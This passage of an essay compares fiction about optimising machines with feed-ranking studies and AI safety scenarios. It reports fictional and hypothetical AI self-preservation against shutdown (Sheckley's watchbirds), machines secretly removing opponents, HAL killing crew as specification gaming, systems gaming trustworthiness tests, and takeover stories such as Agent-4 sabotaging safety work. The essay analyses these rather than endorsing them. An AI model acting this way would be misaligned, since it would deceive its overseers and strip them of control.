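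In the last episode Simone meets Joy, the programmer, who explains that she wrote the first version of Mrs. Davis as a customer app for Buffalo Wild Wings, a chain of chicken restaurants, which turned it down. The app was meant to keep customers satisfied. Joy had described complete customer satisfaction as a holy grail, and the program treated the figure of speech as a real object that somebody ought to find. The wings that users earn by carrying out tasks also come from the restaurant.

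Joy's explanation changes the meaning of the earlier episodes. Simone has been looking for whoever benefits from the quest, but nobody does. Its dangers came from a phrase in a business pitch and an objective that remained in place after the business it was meant for had gone. The factories in *Autofac* also keep following an order after the reason for it has gone, but Dick tells the reader this early on. Hernandez and Lindelof keep viewers guessing at a grand plan for seven episodes, so viewers can enjoy a villain story before learning that this was the wrong way to understand the events.

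The series still misleads viewers a little by having Mrs. Davis bargain, flatter and keep her promise to shut down. They have spent hours watching what seems to be a character by the time Joy says there wasn't one. A program that really pursued customer satisfaction might have refused to shut down, because billions of customers liked the service.

More recent films have cast actors as other kinds of machine. In *Mercy* (2026), Rebecca Ferguson plays an AI judge who gives a detective ninety minutes to lower the calculated probability that he murdered his wife. The audience can at least see the number change as evidence comes in, although it spends most of the film looking at Ferguson's face. *Toy Story 5* (2026) is closer to the subject of feeds. A tablet called Lilypad, voiced by Greta Lee, competes with the toys for a little girl's attention. The toys can argue with Lilypad because it is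 a character, but they couldn't argue with a weight in a formula.

### What users said about their own feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known direct test of engagement ranking on Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

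Milli and colleagues report the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much tweets ordinarily vary. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD), and they left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17 SD). Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75 SD.

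Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the chronological tweets, by 0.06 SD, and its choices made them a little happier as well as angrier. But they valued the political tweets it chose less, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend longer on the site, so on politics it was holding their attention with tweets they would rather not have seen. Orlowski's Ben is a fair portrait of someone reading about politics, but not of someone looking at holiday photographs.

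The researchers also tried the obvious remedy, building each person a new feed from the ten tweets they most wanted out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But nearly all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed.

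This result suggests that measuring the wrong thing is not the platforms' only problem. A feed designed for customer satisfaction, which was Mrs. Davis's objective, would apparently filter out insults aimed at its users but keep those they enjoy. However, the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which the algorithm had picked, so a platform with millions of posts might find polite ones from the other side. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested another approach, in which users set weights on values instead of rating posts. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants were able to build feeds that reflected their chosen values, though this doesn't show how people would behave after a year of using such feeds.

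### Why angry replies bring more of the same

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined the feeds of 715 American X users. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the researchers scored posts on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and compared each user's own values with those in their algorithmic feed and in the feed of accounts they followed. X was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them.

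People mostly chose to follow accounts that shared their values, so they weren't asking for posts they disliked. Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* explains that they liked many posts they agreed with but often replied to posts they objected to, and X's algorithm gave replies far more weight than likes.

Replies were 6.8% of interactions, according to Slashdot's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). If all the other interactions were likes, then under the August weights 100 interactions would bring 34 points from replies and about 47 from likes, so replies would supply roughly 42% of the points. A reply of "this is disgraceful" gives the program nearly the same signal as "tell me more".

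The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, apparently because Democrats objected more to the posts they replied to. The posts X promoted most were about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe.

That may bear on a large field experiment published in *Nature* in February 2026. Over seven weeks in the summer of 2023, researchers assigned nearly 5,000 American X users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports that turning the algorithm on made people's political opinions more conservative. The change lasted after they went back to the chronological feed, partly because they kept following conservative activists they had begun to follow. The algorithm did not significantly change which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

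A viewer of *The Social Dilemma* would probably suspect that someone had planned this. Another explanation, based on the replies, is that Democrats argue with conservative posts and the program responds by showing them more. The experiment can't establish which explanation is right, and both could be. The published code doesn't settle it either. Kumari notes in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X withheld the systems that use its AI model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, on the grounds that spammers would exploit them.

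Evidence that feeds make people more hostile is mixed. Milli and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on how users felt about the other party. But Piccardi and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that moving hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days changed those feelings by about two points on a 100-point scale. That is a small change for one person, but it could matter as an accumulative risk if it happened to millions of people and lasted.

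Joy's explanation in *Mrs. Davis* fits these findings better than the other screen versions do. In it, a program pursues a stand-in for what people want, and the results look like malice to the people affected. But Joy's restaurant chain never wanted her app, whereas X and Meta earn money from attention and constantly maintain their formulas. Orlowski's advertising auctions are closer to the truth here. By Mick's count, X changed the weight on "not interested" four times between August and December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72, and somebody approved each change.

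## Which stories show an optimiser failing without a villain?

Unlike the makers of *Mrs. Davis*, some writers reveal a system's objective early and then trace its consequences. They write about *optimisers*, systems that look for whatever scores best against some objective. An optimiser may be a robot, a trained network or a company.

Five tests help to tell these stories from villain stories:

1. The system pursues the goal that people gave it.
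2. Nobody intends the harm.
3. The early results look good.
4. People hand over control in steps.
5. No single act of heroism ends it.

The tests rule out a machine that rebels and a schemer who directs one. Early success matters because people would soon switch off a system that failed from the start. A heroic ending suggests that the harm came from one machine that somebody could remove. The tests don't measure how good a story is, and *2001* does badly on them.

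### Robots that guard people from harm

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*. Its hero, Underhill, sells clumsy androids in a small town. He finds a new shop full of humanoids, sleek black robots whose Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They offer every home a free trial and ask people to sign over their property in exchange for permanent service.

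Underhill's business collapses the next day. One of his salesmen quits because his own humanoid says he needn't work any more. The bank has received a very large deposit from the newcomers and refuses Underhill another loan. On the way home he drives through a red light. The officer who stops him is a humanoid helping the police "temporarily". It says that driving is much too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver.

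The humanoid has a point about Underhill, who had just endangered other people, but its directive has no term for what people gain by taking risks. Suppose Underhill's son Frank gets 10 units of enjoyment from a game of football, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a broken leg, which would do 2,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 2 units, so a parent who counts both sides would let him play, for a net gain of 8. The humanoids count only the harm. For them, playing scores −2 and sitting still scores 0, so any activity with any risk loses to sitting still, however much people enjoy it. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* describes the result as a ban on anything "dangerous, exciting, or new".

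Nobody in Williamson's story wanted this outcome. The inventor, Sledge, built the humanoids to prevent war, after his own discoveries had led to a terrible one. He also protected their directive against tampering by anyone, including himself. He later tries to destroy their central brain with a new weapon but fails, and the humanoids operate on his brain so that he no longer objects to them. Underhill, who has watched this happen, tells them he is perfectly happy. Williamson wrote the story soon after the atomic bombings of Japan, and azurecurve's *The Humanoid Touch* quotes his worry that inventions made "with the best intentions might have disastrous consequences in the long run".

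The story passes all five tests, though a strict reader might question the word "obey", since the humanoids ignore any order they consider unsafe. The harm comes from one identifiable mind, the central brain that controls every unit. But unlike Knobe's chairman, the humanoids care only about preventing harm, and they don't recognise what they do as harmful. Schlock Value's *"With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson* (2021) calls the robots' extreme helpfulness the story's real genius.

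Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* compares the directive with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Under Asimov's First Law, which takes priority over obedience, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A robot that took "through inaction" literally might confiscate Frank's football too.

Asimov applied the law to a whole economy in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). Four Machines plan production for the four regions of the world, and war and unemployment have disappeared. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices small errors, such as a slight surplus of steel and delays to a canal. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines made these errors on purpose, so that members of a movement opposing them would lose influential jobs. The Machines have extended the First Law from individual human beings to humanity, and they calculate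 that humanity would suffer without them. They therefore remove their opponents as gently as they can, without telling anyone.

The surplus steel shows the gap between harm to a person and harm to humanity. Asimov is especially good on delegation. Over ten generations, engineers used each machine brain to help design the next, and no human can now check the result. Byerley is horrified, while Calvin thinks it may be wonderful. A reader who agrees with her could deny that the optimiser failed, but if the Machines had misjudged what humanity needs, nobody could tell. The story gets only half a mark for intention, because the Machines do choose to harm a few people.

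### A definition of murder that keeps growing

In *Watchbird* (1953), Robert Sheckley states a machine's objective almost as an engineer would. Watchbirds are flying machines that detect a murder before it happens and knock the attacker down with an electric shock. Their circuits define murder as an act of violence in which one living organism breaks, mangles, maltreats or otherwise stops the functions of another. The birds detect chemical and electrical signs that some murderers don't give off, so on these signs alone they would stop only about 70% of murders. The manufacturers therefore add learning circuits, which let each bird look for new kinds of murder and send what it learns to all the others.

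Violent crime falls by half, and then by half again. Then a watchbird knocks out a slaughterhouse worker. Gelsen, one of the manufacturers, is uneasy, but he tells the meat packers to mechanise and goes back to his paperwork. His response is a small case of the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. The birds go on to stop an execution, a farmer whipping his horse, fishermen, a surgeon whose patient then dies, and an old man swatting a fly.

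A factory begins to switch off its birds as they come in for their weekly check. Switching one off stops its functions, so the remaining birds conclude that they are living organisms too and that the engineers are murdering them, and they stop coming in. They have no survival instinct and arrive at self-preservation purely from the definition. The weekly schedule makes this worse because the recall takes days and the birds share news instantly, which gives them plenty of time to learn from it.

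Sheckley then adds a feedback loop. Suppose a town had 100 violent crimes a month and the watchbirds cut them to 25. If they start to count swatted flies as murders, and the townspeople swat 5,000 a month, the count rises to 5,025. Violence now appears fifty times worse than when the birds began, so they infer that mild shocks don't work and begin to kill. They ignore famine because they watch only for acts, and starvation results from a failure to act.

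Macintyre, the chief engineer, thinks they should have told the birds that some things that look like murder aren't. Gelsen replies that they would first have to know exactly what murder is, and that if they knew that, they wouldn't need the watchbirds. His reply is a good argument that they couldn't have written a perfect definition, but a weaker argument against restricting the birds at all. People can recognise most exceptions without being able to define them all, and a design that required human approval for each new kind of murder would have caught the case of the fly. The birds might also have let some murders through while officials deliberated.

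The government orders Hawks, faster machines that hunt watchbirds, and in its hurry leaves out the circuits that would restrict them. Gelsen would rather let the watchbirds wear out, which would take six months to a year. He may be wrong, since people are already starving. In the last lines, a Hawk discovers that there are other living organisms to kill. The story loses only half a mark, because the handover of control is not entirely gradual. The police shrink their homicide squad in stages, but the president installs watchbirds across the whole country at once.

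### A network that prefers checkers

In Peter Watts's *Starfish* (1999), nobody writes down the fatal rule. A microbe called ßehemoth lives around hot vents on the Pacific floor, and would outcompete all other life if it established itself on land. The governments and companies trying to contain it don't trust one another, so they give the decisions to a "smart gel", a network of living nerve tissue that has spent its existence deleting viruses from the internet. They choose the gel at random and all help train it, so that nobody can claim it is biased. The gel can set off nuclear explosions on the sea floor. An executive, Patricia Rowan, says it has done its job so far and they have no complaints.

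Yves Scanlon, a psychologist, asks the gel whether it would rather play chess or checkers. It chooses checkers at once, and he realises that it has learned to prefer simple things. In its old job the gel destroyed viruses and let ordinary files through, and the viruses were always more complex than the files. "Destroy what is harmful" and "destroy what is complex" would have led to the same deletions, so the gel's success could not show which rule it had learned. The two rules first give different answers with ßehemoth, which is simpler than the rest of the living world and also deadly to it. When the gel simulates a contest between ßehemoth and other life, ßehemoth wins about 71% of the time. The gel sides with ßehemoth and looks for a way to move a copy of it somewhere safe.

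AI researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The system does well in training but has learned a different goal that happened to fit the same examples. This differs from specification gaming because the gel isn't exploiting a loophole in its instructions, and its owners' aim of containing the microbe was clear. *Starfish* therefore gets only half a mark on the criterion that the system pursues the goal people gave it.

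Scanlon objects that the gels are black boxes, and Rowan replies that anyone who wants to know how they reason can just ask. When questioned, the gel says that it is conscious because it fits the definition, and that it has no preferences because it lacks the chemistry for emotion. These answers don't reveal the rule it follows, but its answer to a question about board games does. Even a fairly lukewarm Kirkus review singles out the problem that nobody in charge understands how the gels evaluate information.

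Walton (2024), in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, complains that recent stories mostly ignore this kind of system and return to old questions about whether machines can feel. In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, for example, a scientist wants to open the black box of a robot's mind, although the robot narrates the novel and explains herself very well. Walton covers roughly the last decade. Watts's gel, which talks fluently without explaining anything, is older and much closer to a real trained network.

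Watts does rely partly on a guilty person, however. The gel has no malice, but Scanlon lets it continue. The authorities have imprisoned him as a possible carrier, and out of resentment he tells nobody what he has learned, although he knows that speaking up could save the world.

### When a business does the optimising

Marshall Brain's online novel *Manna* (2003) starts in a hamburger restaurant, where a program called Manna replaces the manager. It speaks to each worker through a headset and breaks the job into tiny steps, down to which bin to empty next. Its objective is to run the restaurant well at low cost, and it succeeds. The toilets are clean, customers are pleased, and other chains buy the program to avoid losing business. The objective leaves out the workers' welfare, which becomes obvious when the companies' copies of Manna begin to share records and a worker who argues with one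 copy can no longer get a job from any of them.

The owners in Brain's book know that their employees are suffering, so it gets half a mark for intention. But no individual owner could change much, which makes the problem structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. Robots later replace the workers, and the state houses them in bleak dormitories. The narrator escapes to a model community in Australia because his father once bought him a place in it, but he defeats nobody and the system at home continues.

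In Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), the machines are the victims. A company called Blue Gamma sells digients, digital creatures that learn as children do, as pets in a virtual world. It depends on customers who keep paying, and has plenty at first. But digients need years of attention, and many customers lose interest once the novelty wears off. They suspend their digients, and Blue Gamma closes. The virtual world later becomes obsolete, and the few remaining owners can't afford to move their digients to its successor. A firm offers to pay for the move because it wants to sell copies of the digients as sexual partners.

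Nobody in Chiang's story is cruel, and even the last firm is polite and asks for consent. The story fits the tests awkwardly because its only optimiser is the market. Derek, one of the owners, accepts the firm's offer for his digient Marco, who wants to go. The deal pays for the move but doesn't settle what will happen to the digients afterwards.

*Black Mirror*'s "Common People" (2025) is harsher. Amanda, a teacher, has a brain tumour, and a company called Rivermind replaces the damaged part of her brain with a service it streams from its servers. The operation is free, like the humanoids' trial, but the subscription costs $300 a month. At first she is well. Then the company restricts where she can travel, makes her sleep longer and sells a more expensive plan. She also begins to recite advertisements in front of her class without knowing it.

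A subscription company normally learns it has gone too far when customers leave. Suppose 100 people pay $300 a month, and the company worsens the basic service until 40 of them move to an $800 plan. If the other 60 cancelled, monthly revenue would rise only from $30,000 to $32,000. Rivermind's customers die if they cancel, so the 60 stay and revenue reaches $50,000. The cheerful saleswoman never says she wants to hurt anyone, and she uses the service herself. But the company, like Knobe's chairman, knows what it is doing, so most viewers will blame it.

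### Making the player do it

Frank Lantz's browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017) adapts a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. You play as the AI. At first you make clips one at a time by clicking a button, set a price and sell them. Then you buy machines that make clips automatically. As production grows, people reward you with "trust", which you spend on processors and memory.

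You can also earn trust by solving human problems. A cure for cancer earns 10 units and a cure for male baldness earns 20. Solving these problems can feel benevolent, but you are collecting the 100 units you need to release "HypnoDrones". After you release them, customers, prices and money disappear from the screen and the Earth becomes raw material. Probes then turn the rest of the universe into raw material too. At the end, you can dismantle your own equipment to make the last few clips.

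Lantz makes the player an optimiser by controlling what the screen shows: the number of clips, the rate of production and the next purchase that would increase it, but nothing about the people. Most players understand what the drones must have done, and press the button because the number has stopped rising fast enough. This conveys the pull of an objective better than a speech by a robot could. The game is less convincing about gradual loss of control, because people hand over trust in small amounts until the player takes the rest with a single click.

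### HAL's orders

The American Film Institute ranked HAL 9000 thirteenth on its 2003 list of the greatest screen villains. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) disagrees with this view. It contrasts HAL with Skynet and argues that HAL kills because he follows the logic of his mission, which makes him an example of dangerous obedience rather than rebellion.

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL can't simply obey his orders, because they conflict. Arthur C. Clarke's novel and its sequel, *2010*, explain why. HAL's purpose is to process information accurately, without concealing or distorting it. But officials have ordered him to hide the real reason for the voyage from Bowman and Poole, the two astronauts who are awake. He must also complete the mission, without a crew if necessary. While the astronauts are alive, HAL can't both be truthful with them and keep the secret. If they are dead, there is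 nobody to deceive, and he can satisfy all three orders. On this reading, the murders are a case of specification gaming. The officials could have prevented them by telling Bowman and Poole the truth, or by keeping the secret from HAL as well.

Viewers can reasonably remember a villain from Stanley Kubrick's version, though. HAL reads the astronauts' lips, kills Poole and the sleeping crew members, and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. The film hints at an explanation only after Bowman has disconnected him, when a recorded message reveals that HAL alone on board knew the purpose of the mission. By then the audience has seen a deliberate killer and a brave man who stopped him. The message doesn't mention a conflict in HAL's orders, and the people who wrote them are hundreds of millions of miles away. Another ship with the same computer and orders would be in the same danger, but the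 film gives viewers no reason to think about one.

### How the stories score

In this table, 1 means a work passes the test, ½ means it partly passes, and 0 means it fails. The last column lists which of the four neglected failures the work depicts.

| Work | Goal people gave it | No intended harm | Early success | Control in steps | No heroic end | Total | Failures depicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
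| "With Folded Hands" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Specification gaming, delegation |
| *The Machine Stops* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Delegation, drift |
| "Watchbird" | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 4½ | Specification gaming, correlated failure |
| *Manna* | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4½ | Delegation, correlated failure |
| "Common People" | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4½ | Drift |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | 4 | Delegation |
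| *Universal Paperclips* | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | 4 | Specification gaming, delegation |
| *Autofac* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Specification gaming |
| *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 3½ | None |
| "Computers Don't Argue" | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 3½ | Correlated failure |
| *Mrs. Davis* | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 3½ | Specification gaming, delegation |
| *The Social Dilemma* | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 3½ | Specification gaming |
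| *Starfish* | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 3 | Delegation |
| *Daemon* | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 2½ | None |
| *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1½ | Drift |
| *2001* | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1½ | Specification gaming |
| *The Terminator* | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | None |

Another reader could reasonably change many of these marks by half a point. *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* scores badly because Horizon was a faulty accounting system rather than an optimiser. Most of the other works are in the table because they looked likely to pass, so it can't show how common such stories are.

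Specification gaming and accumulated delegation each appear in seven of the seventeen works. Correlated failure and institutional drift each appear in three, but drift is easier to recognise. Forster's characters get used to the gasps in the music, and Rivermind's service gets worse with each new plan.

Correlated failure is the least depicted, because none of these works shows it in its plainest form. The watchbirds send one another their new definitions, the copies of Manna share their records, and the offices in Dickson's story pass along the same card, so a reader can follow the mistake from one place to the next. Ten lenders that use the same credit model could all refuse the same applicant without communicating. To him, the refusals would look very much like a conspiracy, so a writer who told the story from his side would have to keep explaining why they weren't one.

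## How do safety researchers narrate gradual failure?

A researcher who describes the ten lenders can tell the reader outright that nobody conspired, which is harder for a novelist to do. Since 2019 several AI safety researchers have written scenarios of gradual failure, partly to replace the malevolent machine with something they consider more likely. But because a scenario is still a story, its author has to decide who acts, what the reader can picture and how it ends. Some of these scenarios still end with machines that people can't remove by force.

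### Reported burglaries

Christiano told two stories in *What failure looks like*. In one, machine learning helps institutions reach the goals they can measure, which widens the gap between those goals and the ones they care about. For example, a system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work, but it can't learn in the same way to help Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because no quick test shows whether he chose well.

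The result is specification gaming by a whole society. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a month and victims report 60% of them (the example is adapted from a comment on the post by Donald Hobson). Better patrols would prevent 100 burglaries and cut reports from 600 to 540. A longer crime report form would prevent no burglaries, but if it discouraged enough victims to lower the reporting rate to 50%, reports would fall to 500. A program that learns by trial and error to reduce reported crime would choose the longer form.

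Christiano expects people to catch such tricks for a while and fix the measure each time. He thinks the tricks will eventually become too complicated to follow, and people will hand the fixing to software that also learns by trial and error. Hobson, who was less worried, thought a program would cause several public outcries before it found a trick that nobody noticed, and that the resulting harm would be no worse than that of modern capitalism, as long as nobody built a superintelligence. Neither offered evidence that would settle their disagreement about how long human checking can keep up.

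In the rest of the measurement story, police forces hide their failures and advisers persuade investors that their money is changing the world. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. But people really do get richer, so informed people can reasonably disagree about whether anything is wrong.

The story is hard to picture. Its only named people, Bob and Alice, disappear after two paragraphs. It is also so close to ordinary life that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether it described the future or the present. Tobias Baumann, another commenter, pointed out that organisations already chase what is easy to measure, and suggested it might be best to give up "tales of doom altogether".

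### The half with the robot armies

Christiano's other story comes closer to having characters, because he imagines that training sometimes produces systems that seek influence for themselves. Such a system would do well in training, because good performance is a way to gain influence. Tests of trustworthiness might not remove it, since it has a strong reason to work out what the testers want.

Suppose developers start with 1,000 systems, 10 of which seek influence, and discard any system that fails a test. If the straightforward systems pass each test 90% of the time and the influence-seekers 99%, about five straightforward systems and six influence-seekers will remain after 50 tests. The argument works only if influence-seekers are better at passing tests, since they would otherwise stay at 1% of the total. Christiano found this plausible but admitted he didn't know how often training would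 produce influence-seekers.

In his story, these systems make themselves useful for years. A few fail early, such as an automated company that disappears with the money. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack disrupts many systems at once. The influence-seekers now have more to gain from the chaos than from good behaviour, and generals may find that nobody carries out their orders.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubted this step because the most influential systems would also have the most to lose, so they might police one another. He compared them to world leaders, who could all launch coups on the same day but have no way to organise it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied that this can happen without much organisation, as when many Chinese commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century.

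Carl Shulman, who also studies risks from advanced AI, objected that the wording misled readers into believing that Christiano's scenarios involved no robot armies. He thought AI systems in either story would end up controlling military force that humanity couldn't overcome. As evidence of the misreading, he cited a Vox article that took the measurement story to be about human irrelevance and "influence" to mean skill at persuading people.

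Christiano agreed that Vox had misread him, that he had described the end state badly, and that robot armies were an important part of the influence story. But he resisted adding them to the measurement story. He wrote that developers could probably train systems not to kill people, and that a reader who pictured armies would think this solved the problem. He also thought people would have lost their chance to act long before any army appeared, so a story about the army would place the failure at the wrong moment.

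But Christiano conceded that the gradual period might be very short, with a robot takeover perhaps a year later. He remarked that if machines had built structures around the sun by 2050, perhaps nobody would care much what had happened in 2048. He later wrote that power-seeking by misaligned AI is the main way the failures of measurement would become permanent. Christiano therefore keeps the takeover but draws the reader's attention to the years before it, when people could still prevent it.

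Two other comments show how hard it is to get the level of detail right. Wei Dai worried that a vivid story about one risk would stick in readers' minds and make them think it was the main or only one. He listed others, including AI propaganda that leaves everyone effectively insane. Ngo thought the post had too little detail. When he returned to quote its examples of influence-seeking systems, he found only that automated systems "go off the rails", with no description of what they did. He lowered his estimate of how likely the scenario was.

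### One story with three casts

The AI researcher Andrew Critch told a more concrete story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021). In it, companies buy software that advises managers and soon does the managers' jobs. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated ones, in mining, construction and utilities, start to trade mainly with one another and form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They replace their human workers and give them very generous retirement packages.

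People enjoy plentiful cheap goods, which makes it almost impossible to sue the companies, because courts applying American competition law mainly consider whether consumers are worse off. The companies stop using banks, so auditors can't trace their money. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

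Critch then told two more versions of the story, which also end in extinction. In the second, the software replaces engineers before managers. In the third, the banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster, so the strict countries relax their rules or lose importance.

This is a clever way to write about a structural risk. Critch changes the companies and professions, and competition still produces the same result, so readers can see that the ending doesn't depend on any one of them. He calls this kind of competition a robust agent-agnostic process, one that keeps going whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up, so it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere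 than to hold one person back.

Critch chose not to treat the process as an agent, unlike Alexander, who had called it Moloch. His remedies are therefore practical, such as reducing competitive pressure and changing the rules for how companies deal with one another.

The production web has no mastermind, but Critch's ending depends on misaligned machines as well as competition. If every automated company served its shareholders, the shareholders would still own everything the companies earned, and could spend some of it on keeping the air breathable. They might fail to agree on how to share the cost, like the owners of the fish farms, but they would have the money and the motive. Critch's companies don't serve their shareholders. Their goals are "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from training in the early days of the software, and their facilities are "well-defended", so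 people can't remove the machines by force.

### A perfect storm in 2040

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh named the two kinds of story in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The *decisive* hypothesis is that AI could cause an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

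The accumulative hypothesis depends on resilience. Suppose a hospital keeps three days of fuel for its generators, and engineers normally restore power within two, so a blackout is only a nuisance. Then an economic slump leads the hospital to cut its reserve to two days, and cyberattacks elsewhere keep the engineers so busy that repairs take four. The same blackout now kills patients. Neither change looked dangerous when it happened, and different people may have been responsible for each.

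Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals hack people's refrigerators and mirrors to steal their identities, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, nobody trusts official announcements, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

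Kasirzadeh calls her scenario a "perfect storm", a phrase that a disaster film made popular in 2000, and it ends much like a disaster film, with a sudden attack on the power grids. Kim Stanley Robinson put his sudden disaster, a heatwave, at the start of his climate novel. Kasirzadeh calls the attack "orchestrated", which implies an attacker, but she never says who planned it. A novelist would probably have to name somebody, but the omission suits her argument, since a weakened society could collapse after almost any shock.

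Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that civilisations have often collapsed without humanity dying out. She argues that the world is now far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads fast but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because trade and travel recovered. Her practical advice doesn't depend on whether humanity would die out. She proposes separate bodies to monitor different parts of society and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for risks that build up across many banks.

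### When nobody needs people

Kasirzadeh's and Critch's accounts both depend on something breaking or running out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which everything could keep working. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to function. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote and shop, but much of their power comes from how little gets done without them. This is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that could run without people.

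Safety researchers use the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply it for wages, and customers can buy it because they earn wages too. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, and pay for work is about 60%. If machines did the work more cheaply, most people would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, including $80 billion from taxes on people's work. A strike that stops a quarter of that work for a year costs it $20 billion. If automation shrinks the revenue from people's work to $8 billion and taxes on AI companies make up the difference, a year-long strike that stops a quarter of the remaining work costs it $2 billion. Citizens can still vote, but the government has much less to lose by ignoring them. Kulveit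 and colleagues compare this to states that can neglect their citizens because they live on oil revenue. Automating the army could also remove the chance that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd.

Culture has also depended on people, because a belief that destroyed its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to one another's work could keep such a belief going. An early and mostly harmless example is Sydney, the moody personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training material for later models. Other companies' models can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

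People's losses in the economy, culture and the state can reinforce one another, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. For example, the state could make up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on the state just when the state stopped depending on them. Companies that profit from automation would also use their money to influence politics and public opinion.

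The argument is weaker if automation stays incomplete. A small group of irreplaceable workers, such as the engineers who keep the power on, could still force a government to negotiate. Kulveit and colleagues make the large but not unusual assumption, among people who worry about advanced AI, that machines will eventually outcompete people in almost every role.

Of the gradual scenarios, theirs depends least on a takeover. In its milder version people grow richer while losing their say, and in its harsher version they can't afford land or energy. Their account has no characters or scenes. Its most memorable image is of people as cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they don't understand. The harshest passages also describe a state that treats human beings as threats to manage, which is closer to the machine ruler of a *Matrix* film than to a process nobody intended.

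### The AI with a name

*AI 2027*, the best-known recent scenario, uses a much more familiar plot. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it with four co-authors in April 2025. It tells, month by month, a version of an older story by Nick Bostrom in which an AI prepares in secret, turns on its makers and takes over. Kokotajlo had pointed out in a 2019 comment on Christiano's post that the post's influence-seeking systems follow the same steps as Bostrom's AI.

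A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of AIs to speed up its own research, while China tries to steal them. By the autumn of 2027 its best model, Agent-4, is doing most of the research. OpenBrain's staff find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their safety work and planning to make its successor loyal to itself. A committee has to decide whether to keep using it, with China only months behind.

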